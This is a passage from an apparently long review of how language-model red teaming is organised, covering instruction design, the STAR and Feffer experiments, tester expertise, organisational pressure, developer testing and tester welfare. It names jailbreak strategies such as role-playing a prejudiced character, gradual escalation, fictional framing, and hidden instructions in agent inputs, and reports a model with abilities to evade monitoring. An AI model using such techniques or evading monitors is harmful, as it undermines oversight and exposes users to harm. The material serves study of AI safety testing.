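The collection had at least two gaps. The models had trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on their coding ability, such as requests for malicious programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but kept them less prescriptive to encourage creativity. The dataset also lacked a type of attack that had worked in informal testing by Anthropic's staff, who asked the model to play a malevolent character and got offensive text in that role. This gap is more surprising, since the suggestion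 about an extremist's style was similar.

Collecting more attacks from the same people might not have filled these gaps. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a certain kind of attack. The chance that nobody in a group of 324 thinks of it is 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%, but in a group of 50 it is about 61%. If nobody thinks of it, mentioning it in the instructions helps, but having each person write a thousand attacks doesn't.

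### Assigned harms: STAR

Google DeepMind tried a much more prescriptive approach in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe 8,360 conversations between 225 red-teamers and a proprietary model. Software generated new instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters:

1. the rule to make the model break, from a content safety policy
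2. how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
3. a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
4. a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
5. for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

The 15 groups were four races, three genders and eight combinations of race and gender. The software picked one at random. The researchers paid people for their time, so nobody had a reason to rush.

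To study coverage, the STAR paper compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from its own dataset, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the 2023 DEF CON event and a set that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behaviour. The researchers used software to group similar conversations into 20 clusters, then labelled the clusters by hand. The shares below come from their counts, with some clusters combined.

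| Subject | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or hate against groups | 51% | 15% | 7% |
| Crime, drugs, weapons and other malicious acts | 7% | 45% | 9% |
| Medical and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | Under 1% | 3% | 25% |
| Software and image analysis | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Three largest clusters combined | 56% | 52% | 43% |

STAR's red-teamers mostly attacked what they were instructed to attack, so the instructions gave the researchers control. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that this control did not make the conversations more clustered than in the other projects. They base this on looking at a map of the conversations, but the counts are weak evidence against it, because STAR had a larger share of its conversations in its three biggest clusters than any other project did.

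Weidinger and colleagues describe the other two projects as more open-ended, whereas the DEF CON event had 21 set challenges, which helps to explain why so many of its conversations were about private data and mathematics. The projects also differed in their models, participants and pay. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was not a controlled experiment and that differences in the models' writing styles may have affected the clusters.

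The table also shows how much a ranking of harms depends on the sorting method. Crime and malicious acts dominate Anthropic's dataset here, but discrimination was the most common harm when Anthropic's reviewers labelled a different sample.

An assigned list, like an open request, can miss a subject. None of the sampled STAR conversations fell into the cluster on software and image analysis, which held 13% of the user-flagged conversations.

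STAR covered the area it targeted fairly evenly, except for attacks on non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough participants from those groups. This coverage let them look for patterns that would be hard to see in an open-ended collection. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any single race or gender, but some combinations of the two mattered. For example, in an exploratory analysis, it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men.

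This kind of detail requires a lot of data. Fifteen groups, two rules and three levels of adversariality make 90 combinations. Collecting 100 conversations for each would take 9,000, more than the whole project collected on all its rules.

#### Matching people to the group under attack

STAR normally assigned conversations about a demographic group to annotators from that group, but also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Group members judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) Most of the gap came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. The difference for stereotypes was small enough to be due to chance. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

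The researchers also planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its own members. Members got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. So matching changed which failures annotators accepted, or a(x), but had no detectable effect on p(x).

Annotators who were given a written rule still did not agree especially often. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, STAR's annotators scored 0.47 on whether the model had broken a rule. Anthropic's three reviewers, who had no definition of harm, scored 0.55 on whether an attack had succeeded. The two projects used different statistics and covered different harms, so the gap means little. But STAR's annotators still had to interpret its rules, and they disagreed, for instance, about whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes"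 it.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gave comparable groups different instructions. Feffer and colleagues did, using a model as the attacker. They started with five real sets of instructions:

- Anthropic's from 2022
- Meta's from 2021
- those for the 2025 agent contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI)
- Gray Swan's for professionals testing the security of computer systems
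- those from a study at KAIST, a South Korean university.

A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of these five templates for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the medium version named loss of life, and the specific version also asked for instructions to make a particular poison.

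The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set. The attacks did not work as first written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an automated method in which the attacker gets the target's answer and a score, then tries again. They ran the attacks 22,500 times in total across five target models with downloadable weights, and 20,812 runs gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success.

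| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of specificity differed between harms, which the overall figures don't show. As instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7% when the instructions gave a specific example.

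The largest target, GLM-5.2, failed in 13.9% of attacks from the broad physical-harm instructions, but only about 5% of those from the medium and specific versions. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggered refusals. They suggest that definitions may have a similar effect, while examples give the attacker something to imitate.

They also estimated how much success varied with the kind of harm and with the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They concluded that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

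### Problems with the comparison

That conclusion depends heavily on which models they tested. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the typical change in odds from switching targets rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. From the same 17% starting point, that could mean a rise to about 54% or a fall to about 3%. The choice of harm therefore matters about as much as the choice of model only when the models have similar defences. The estimate for harms is also rough because it is based on only three harms.

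The experiment's strongest evidence is on specificity, because the researchers varied it within every template. Broad instructions still had a higher success rate than medium ones when the researchers added the frontier model to the targets and when a frontier model wrote the attacks. But the three levels sometimes differed in more than specificity. The broad autonomy instructions concerned people's ability to make their own decisions, the medium version concerned copyright and other intellectual property, and the specific version asked for a long passage from a novel. The change of subject could explain the drop in success.

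The evidence on examples and definitions is much weaker, because the researchers did not add or remove them within a template. They only compared templates that already differed:

| | No definitions | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | KAIST, Gray Swan | Meta |
| Examples | Anthropic | UK AISI |

The UK AISI template counts as having both examples and definitions, and the KAIST and Gray Swan templates count as having neither. The results for examples and definitions therefore differ because of Anthropic's and Meta's templates. If each template had about the same number of usable attacks, the averages imply that attacks based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's.

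Many things could explain that gap. Meta's template called for short, inoffensive messages, and the attacker followed this literally. Before refinement, one of its attacks was just the words "mental health", and another asked for motivation to get back on track. A model can't fail by answering a harmless message, so Meta's low success rate may have little to do with its definitions.

Other templates also kept features suited to their original purpose. Gray Swan's template was about testing computer systems, and its version for physical harm led the attacker to propose checking whether a roof hatch would open without a key.

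When a frontier model wrote the attacks, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083 and 0.182). Both became highly significant after the researchers removed the template variable, which accounted for other differences between the templates. They say they removed it because it overlapped with the other two variables, but removing it doesn't separate the effects of examples and definitions from those other differences. The thousands of attacks came from only five templates, so there are still only five cases for studying what examples and definitions do.

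The results for length have a similar weakness, since the original KAIST template had 73 words and the UK AISI one had 373. Length also had no significant effect in a separate analysis of the frontier target.

Attack success rate does not measure coverage either, since many successes can come from one trick. Feffer and colleagues say that instructions determine which risks an exercise covers. This is plausible, and STAR supports it, but Feffer and colleagues did not count how many different harms or methods each set of instructions produced.

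People may respond to instructions differently from models. A person can ignore a poor example or draw on personal experience, whereas the attacker model often copied the form of its instructions. Feffer and colleagues don't regard their simulations as a substitute for studies of human red-teamers.

### How examples affect what people write

Some evidence about people comes from ordinary crowdsourcing, where nobody is trying to make a model fail. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets of language tasks, most of them question answering. They identified the most common word pattern in each set of example questions, then searched for it in the questions workers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions.

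In one dataset, about 36% of the examples shown to workers asked for a name in much the same words, and so did nearly 60% of the questions the workers wrote. Providing more examples did not reliably help, since several of the datasets in which the pattern became even more common had a relatively large number of examples.

Similar wording doesn't prove that people copied the examples, because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. If researchers ask for questions about the length of an event, many people will begin with "how long". To test whether the examples affected the wording, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with and without examples.

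| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions using "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Different patterns in duration questions | 10 | 4 |
| Reference questions asking for a name | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns in reference questions | 9 | 5 |

The task accounts for some of the repetition, since 38% of duration questions used "how long" even without examples. But the examples seem to have made people's questions much more alike. The test had only ten participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

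Copying examples may be less of a problem in red teaming, at least when people earn a bonus for success, because the bonus gives them a reason to abandon an example that doesn't work, although they could still keep copying one that does. Letting people choose their own topics may also have reduced copying in Anthropic's study.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a KAIST study, shows how human red-teamers used a list of suggested methods. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, who often face prejudice about their education. Each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. They could use a card with six strategies, which the researchers illustrated with unrelated subjects to avoid steering people towards particular attacks.

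Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. One strategy from the card, asking the model to play a prejudiced character, appeared in 37 attempts (45%). One person used it in five of eight attacks, with characters that included an interviewer and a blind date. Role-play was the most common method here, although Anthropic's staff had found it missing from their own dataset.

The card may have contributed to this, but role-play was also much better known by the time of the KAIST study, and no group worked without a card. Participants still invented methods of their own. Kim and colleagues identified one strategy that was not on the card, which was to intensify a conversation gradually. Participants also drew on their own lives, such as a former private tutor who wrote a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor and then belittles the tutor's university to a friend.

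Some participants wanted examples closer to their task, including other people's successful attacks. These would probably have helped them succeed more often, but might also have made the attacks more alike. To reduce this problem in ordinary datasets, Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each person a different random selection. A red-teaming project could do the same with strategies, though none of these studies tested it.

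### Creativity and coverage

An open request makes sense when organisers don't know what they are looking for. Ganguli and colleagues found small groups of attacks involving subtle misinformation and animal abuse, which a short list of obvious harms could easily have left out. But an open request doesn't guarantee varied attacks, because people tend to begin with what is familiar and the payment rule may then reward them for sticking to it.

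Telling people to be creative may help a little. Feffer and colleagues cite research going back to 1957 in which this instruction made people's responses more creative, though later studies found that the effect depends on the task and the rest of the instructions. Being told to be creative won't give people knowledge they lack. For example, someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can write code is unlikely to think of asking for malicious code, however creative they try to be.

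Assigned harms are better when organisers already know which risks matter and need enough attempts at each. They also make it easier to interpret finding no failures, because the developer knows that people tried. But red-teamers may spend all their time on the list and miss a more serious problem outside it. Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed instructions can hinder experts, and suggest giving experts the parameters as a starting point instead of a requirement.

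Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open exploration with a list of known types of attack. A project could begin with open requests, add whatever people find to a list, and then assign each item to several people. It could keep some sessions open throughout so that the list continues to grow. With 1,000 sessions, for example, it might assign 700 across 35 harms, which gives 20 attempts at each, and leave 300 open.

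The right split between open and specific instructions is unknown. Finding it would take an experiment that randomly assigned people to one or the other, paid them in the same way, and counted the distinct failures each group found. Giving examples to half of each group would also show whether the examples help people find more kinds of failure or only more cases of the same kind.

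## Who does the attacking: crowdworkers, hobbyists, professionals and developers' own teams

Instructions can point people towards a harm, but they can't supply the expertise to find it. Red-teamers need some mix of:

- skill at manipulating models, such as knowing several ways round a refusal
- knowledge of the subject, to judge whether an answer is correct and would help someone do harm
- experience of the harm, such as having been the target of a particular insult or scam.

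People can have any one of these without the others. For example, a practised jailbreaker who knows no chemistry may get a chatbot to explain how to make a poisonous gas and report a serious failure, even though the method would produce nothing dangerous. A chemist would see the mistake, but might give up at the chatbot's first refusal and never see the answer.

Suppose a chatbot uses a slur in a minority language. Someone who grew up being called the word will recognise it, even if the chatbot uses it as though it were the group's ordinary name. A jailbreaker who doesn't speak the language could get the same reply and discard it as a failed attempt. A linguist might know the dictionary meaning but not that people have started using the word as an insult.

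Skill mostly raises the chance that an attack works, while knowledge and experience mostly affect which outputs people report and which ones reviewers accept. All three also limit what people try, because people rarely attempt an attack if they couldn't tell whether it had worked.

A red-teamer's qualifications are only a rough guide to whether they can judge a model's answer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, each with a list of statements to mark as true or false. Astra got the whole list right 56% of the time, while 36 virology experts had averaged 22%. The scoring gave no credit for a partly correct list, so the experts knew more than their average suggests. Even so, a red-teamer with a doctorate in virology may not be able to tell whether such a model's advice is right. Another OpenAI test includes troubleshooting questions that the company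 says only people who have tried the procedure can answer.

Knowing a subject also doesn't always mean knowing how users will react. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming. One was building a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. He had no complaint about the questionnaires it sent, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they received them from an AI.

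### Hobbyists and professionals in ChatGPT's first weeks

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

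Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or for fun. One described spending an hour or two trapped in an experiment he hadn't really meant to start. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Others had more practical reasons. Some worked on company red teams, one wanted to be hired to do this work, and another reached about 100,000 people by posting a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

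Attackers judged success differently depending on their motives. Professionals looked for ways the model could fail, while hobbyists often wanted to make it follow their instructions. Many attacks had no fixed end point, and people stopped when the output seemed good enough. Most recreational attackers spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

Some of the hobbyists' goals were games, such as getting a model to give a drug recipe, suggest crimes or explain how to turn the world into paper clips. These work well as games because the model clearly isn't supposed to answer, and an answer makes a good screenshot. Showing that a model gives women slightly worse career advice doesn't give hobbyists such a clear win, so they probably test for it less often.

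Several participants doubted that offensive language was among the most serious harms. One argued that a rude reply seen only by the person who provoked it was "not a big deal". Participants more often brought up misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of hijacking products built on language models. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study produced much offensive language, though their instructions had asked for it. A project that recruits hobbyists may therefore get a different list of failures from one that recruits crowdworkers, even if it pays and instructs them the same way.

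Hobbyists and professionals shared methods. Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques, including rewriting a request as code, setting it in a fictional world and building up to it gradually. People found many of these in each other's posts. One participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were actively doing this work, and compared their exchanges to improvised theatre. One professional team first tried a systematic method from academic research, but for its next targets it started again and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. Hiring professionals alongside hobbyists may therefore have added less variety than you would expect from the number of people.

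One of the 12 strategies depends on cultural knowledge. The attacker avoids slurs and refers to a group indirectly, for example through a religious symbol or a historical event, to see whether the model responds with a stereotype. Someone unfamiliar with the group would struggle to choose a suitable reference or to notice a subtle stereotype in the reply.

Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can work out an attack success rate. One participant recommended working more systematically by crossing a list of 10 to 20 kinds of attack with a list of attributes such as race, age and body type, then testing each combination. Google DeepMind's STAR project later did something similar with its templates.

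The interviewees shared their attacks openly and were willing to discuss them, so it isn't surprising that they reported no malicious aims. Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming. Their findings also date from a time when breaking a model was easy. One participant said that any model could be provoked into misbehaving, and he couldn't think of a case in which his team had failed.

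### Few direct comparisons

Few studies have given the same red-teaming task to people with different kinds of expertise. Inie and colleagues summarise one by Yu and colleagues, in which 92 people from various backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People without training in computing could do it, but those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. This is some evidence that skill helps, though the ratings may partly reflect confidence, and the result doesn't show whether chemists or nurses can judge answers better than other people.

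STAR comes closest to testing the effect of experience. In STAR, belonging to the group under attack affected how people judged answers but had no detectable effect on how often their attacks worked. The above-median participants in the harassment experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter aren't evidence about experience, because the researchers picked them out by their results, not their expertise.

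In a better experiment, researchers could recruit experienced jailbreakers and chemists with no practice at attacking models. Some would work alone, some with a colleague of the same kind, and some in mixed pairs. Everyone would have the same number of hours with the same model, and a separate panel of chemists would grade the answers without knowing who had obtained them. If mixed pairs found more than pairs of jailbreakers or pairs of chemists, developers would have good reason to build mixed teams instead of looking for rare people with both skills.

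The shortage of comparisons matters more because one part of the field draws on a narrow range of people. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets for red teaming language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

The red-teamers' training affected how they saw the task. Twenty of the 22 described red teaming as a search through a vast range of possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. They judged their work by its attack success rate, how much of that range it covered, and how varied the prompts were. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting bad content, with "bad" defined in advance. Neither approach requires much contact with people who have experienced the harm.

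Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages, so their data would miss any failure that takes more than one message to produce. One participant said he didn't much like work that only involved rewriting prompts, because it contributed little technically. Researchers who share this view have more to gain from developing a new search method than from using an existing method to find a neglected harm.

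Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited interviewees through public datasets and papers and left out work on images, code and security exploits, so their results don't describe professional security testers. Three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60. This difference could easily be chance, but the study has little first-hand evidence about industry.

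### Pressure inside organisations

Ren and colleagues looked more closely at what happens inside organisations by interviewing people including staff red-teamers, contractors, engineers who also did red teaming, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews can't show how common each problem is, even in China, but they do show how organisations can fail to act on a finding.

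Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious problem found that late can delay the launch, so managers have a reason to hope testers won't find one. One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to save trouble later.

Another contractor's team attacked a weather-prediction system. The testers generated false disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be useful for promoting the product on social media. The team also found a way to pause sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders could not fix the underlying weakness, and managers ordered the team to stop. The red-teamers had found a fundamental flaw but had no power to make anyone redesign the system.

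Red-teamers often had little status to back their arguments. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Compliance rules can narrow the search before it starts. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list, and one of them said their discussions never went beyond it. This kind of test can be thorough and still have almost no chance of finding a harm that doesn't involve a listed word. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst one and being the safest would mean worse service for customers.

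Working closely with developers can also make attacks more predictable. One researcher said that red-teamers who know how colleagues trained a model look for flaws that the training suggests, and become less creative. The outside expert recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack that was already online, since the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction encourages new ideas, but the manager was assuming that the fixes worked. Rerunning old attacks is an easy way to check, and OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

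Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and basing the tests on research with users. Early testing makes problems easier to fix, though developers would still need a test near the end because the product will have changed. They also found that some university researchers reported failures directly to regulators, which company staff mostly avoided.

Employees of American technology companies may face similar pressures. Gillespie and colleagues argue that staff red-teamers usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns publicly. Their essay, written at Microsoft Research, uses no new interviews or internal Microsoft information. It gives good reasons to expect pressure but does not measure how often that pressure changes what a team reports.

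### What developers report about their testers

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and online trust and safety, to help test it. The 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes outside testing by specialist organisations. The table compares four of these organisations with a public bounty that Anthropic ran for Claude Fable 5.

| Tester | Subject | Access or time | Published result |
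|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, lab-related tasks and refusals | Several pre-release versions, including one that doesn't refuse | Record scores on some tests but not on others |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Isolated systems with no public internet access | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on its largest test (previous model: 34) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whether others could monitor the model's reasoning | Raw reasoning, but limited time | Four tests finished, but none of the model working as an agent |
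| Gray Swan | Instructions hidden in material an agent reads | A version with safeguards on | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts (previous model: 27.0%) |
| Public bounty (Fable 5) | Jailbreaks | About 1,000 hours in total | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none that worked generally |

A developer can make up for expertise that testers lack by changing the access it gives them. OpenAI gave SecureBio a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so biologists could examine the model's knowledge without needing to be good at jailbreaking. SecureBio also tested two versions with safeguards. With both kinds of access, testers can separate what a model is able to do from how hard it is to get past its safeguards.

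The UK AI Security Institute had less success. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but limited time and access kept the institute from testing directly whether Astra would succeed. It also reported that, in long simulated cyberattacks, the summaries of Astra's reasoning offered to users were missing in up to 80% of cases.

Anthropic's 2026 cards also combine specialists with open testing. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk from automated AI research. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes internal and external red teaming of safeguards against cyberattacks. The Claude Sonnet 5 card also covers more everyday areas of harm, including child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and political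 bias. For attacks that use hidden instructions, it describes external red teaming and a live bounty.

OpenAI's outside testers similarly concentrated on severe or technical risks. For everyday harms such as self-harm and eating disorders, OpenAI mostly reports benchmarks based on difficult conversations with real users. These benchmarks can capture situations that no specialist would think of, but they only include harms that somebody noticed and labelled.

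Access caused a different problem with Fable 5, the public version of a more capable model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 has filters that pass certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that, as a result, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older model. On one benchmark, the share of prompts refused or passed on reached 100%. Such tests measure what a customer would get, but they can badly underestimate what the underlying model could do if someone got past the filters.

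#### How much work the numbers represent

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours for the Fable 5 bounty, or one attempt every 36 seconds. Either most attempts were single short messages or software sent many of them. If a serious attack takes an hour, which is well within the range that the hobbyists of 2022 described, 1,000 hours would cover about 1,000 serious attacks. The hours are therefore probably a better guide to effort than the number of attempts. The result is still impressive compared with the early models, which people expected to break every time.

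Automated systems now do much of the attacking. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get a model to carry out a cyberattack task and could go back a step whenever the model blocked it. According to SC Media, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

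OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, both to train its models to resist hidden instructions and to test them afterwards. On the internal test, attacks succeeded against 3.77% of the previous model's responses and 0.21% of Astra's, an 18-fold improvement. On attacks taken from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, the chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, only a 3.5-fold improvement.

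The two tests use different scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the difference between people and software. But we would expect such a gap if a model learns to resist the attacker used to train it better than it resists other attackers. OpenAI accounts for this risk in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data. A similar worry applies to staff red-teamers who know their colleagues' defences too well.

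In the Astra tests, OpenAI's own security experts supervised the model while it looked for unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system. They were not allowed to offer it ideas or steer its research, because the purpose was to measure what it could do alone. Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. An expert attacker could presumably do more with the model, but the test wasn't designed to show how much more.

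### The case for narrow scope and secrecy, and the case against

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. It also developed three detailed scenarios to help test its biological safeguards, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It shared these only with selected outside experts because they could help someone plan an attack. The public account of its safeguards is a summary of a longer internal report.

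OpenAI also explains why it concentrates on certain failures. It is less concerned about a single biological answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need help tailored to their problem over many steps. It focuses its tests of dangerous knowledge on biology over chemistry because biological attacks could do more damage. This is a sensible use of limited time, but OpenAI uses the biology results as an indicator for both fields, so it could miss a weakness that exists only in chemistry.

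Gillespie and colleagues object that companies are making decisions about values in private. Developers decide what counts as harmful, choose the people who look for it, and give outside researchers few chances to study the process. The essay compares this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own employees' sense of what was harmful and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. It also says that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems red teams found have been fixed.

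Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a reason to care about safety, since a company whose chatbot behaves reliably could win a large share of the market. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to look for failures that paying customers would notice, such as a customer-service bot that makes things up, but a weaker incentive to look for failures that mainly hurt people who aren't customers.

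Distinguishing between kinds of information resolves much of this disagreement. Publishing a working attack or a plan involving a pathogen would help attackers, but they would gain very little from the number of testers, their backgrounds, the hours they spent and the share of their findings that led to a fix. Readers need these details to judge what a clean result means. A detailed list of harms that nobody tested is harder to classify, since attackers could use it to decide where to start. Developers could give that list to a government institute or to trusted outside experts, as OpenAI did with its scenarios.

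Better disclosure would let outsiders notice if a company gave its testers three days, or if it tested for a harm without involving anyone who had experienced it. It would not remove the commercial pressures on testers.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking members of marginalised groups to describe how they are mistreated can become exploitative, especially if they are unpaid. Companies may also rely on their own minority employees to provide a range of views. Some outside experts receive prestige, free use of a model or the prospect of a job instead of money. Paying people properly for their experience would partly address this objection, but a one-off payment gives them no say in what the developer does with the results.

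### Strain on testers

Red-teamers may have to think like a child abuser or a terrorist, work out what that person would ask, and then read the answer closely enough to grade it. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. Unlike moderators, who review material other people have made, red-teamers try to get the model to produce it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this can cause "moral injury", distress from acting against one's own moral code. They also note that little research has examined how red teaming in particular affects people, so the size of the risk is unknown.

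Most of the companies described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said that staff had to look after their own mental health, and some felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress. Images and video were particularly hard to deal with. The company developing the therapy chatbot did better, arranging for a counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress while helping to test it.

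Organisers can warn people about the content, encourage breaks and provide counselling. Nobody used the on-call therapists at the 2023 DEF CON event, which the organisers took as a sign that it had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't realise they need help. Support from colleagues seems to help content moderators. Confidentiality agreements can make it harder to speak up about working conditions, and red-teamers may not want to expose their families to what they have seen.

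Another protection is to let people choose topics they can tolerate, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers in 2022. This can leave large gaps in coverage. Suppose 100 people make 40 attempts each, spread evenly over eight topics, so that each topic gets 500 attempts. If 90 of them avoid one topic and the other ten don't change their plans, that topic gets only 50 attempts. A failure that occurs in 1% of independent attempts would have a 99% chance of turning up at least once in 500 attempts, but only about a 40% chance in 50.

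The people who opt out may also be the ones whose judgement matters most. Someone who has been stalked, for example, might recognise a dangerous answer about tracking a former partner sooner than anyone else, but might also have the most reason to avoid producing such answers. The people who remain could be less sensitive to the harm, and so more likely to grade a bad reply as acceptable. None of these studies measured either effect.

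Taking the choice away is worse for testers and may also be unfair. At one company in the study by Ren and colleagues, mostly men tested for AI-generated pornography at first. When some said they were uncomfortable, managers reassigned them or they left. Women, who had less room to object, gradually took over the work because managers considered them more "stable" and less likely to quit.

A project can let testers opt out of topics and still maintain coverage if it counts attempts by topic during testing. The organisers could then see which topics were short of attempts and recruit people who had agreed to work on them, offering them shorter sessions and counselling. They should also publish the final counts, so that readers don't mistake a topic that most testers avoided for one in which the model did well.

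Automated attackers could take over some of the worst topics, but people still have to check that the software recognises harmful answers. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people must label disturbing material to train the tools that would spare them from it. Gillespie and colleagues cite *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, for the view that red teaming will always need people. They worry that as automation spreads, companies will forget the people who remain and spend less on their care.

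## Do red-team attacks resemble real misuse?

Suppose red-teamers attack a new model 10,000 times and succeed 100 times. It is tempting to conclude from this 1% attack success rate that the model poses little risk in the real world. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Red-teamers want the same things from the model as misusers do.
2. They have similar skill, time and tools.
3. They reach the model through the same channels.
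4. Judges count as failures the outputs that do harm in the world.

Even if all four hold, a low rate can add up to a lot of harm when there is a lot of misuse. Let M be the number of misuse attempts, m(x) the share of them that are of kind x, and h(x) the average harm when one succeeds. Adding up over all kinds, the expected harm is

M × Σ m(x)p(x)h(x),

while the red team's attack success rate is Σ q(x)p(x). Only p(x) appears in both, and even that can differ, since misusers may be better or worse at attacking than red-teamers. Testing the premises therefore requires evidence about what misusers do.

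### Conversations and prompts from real users

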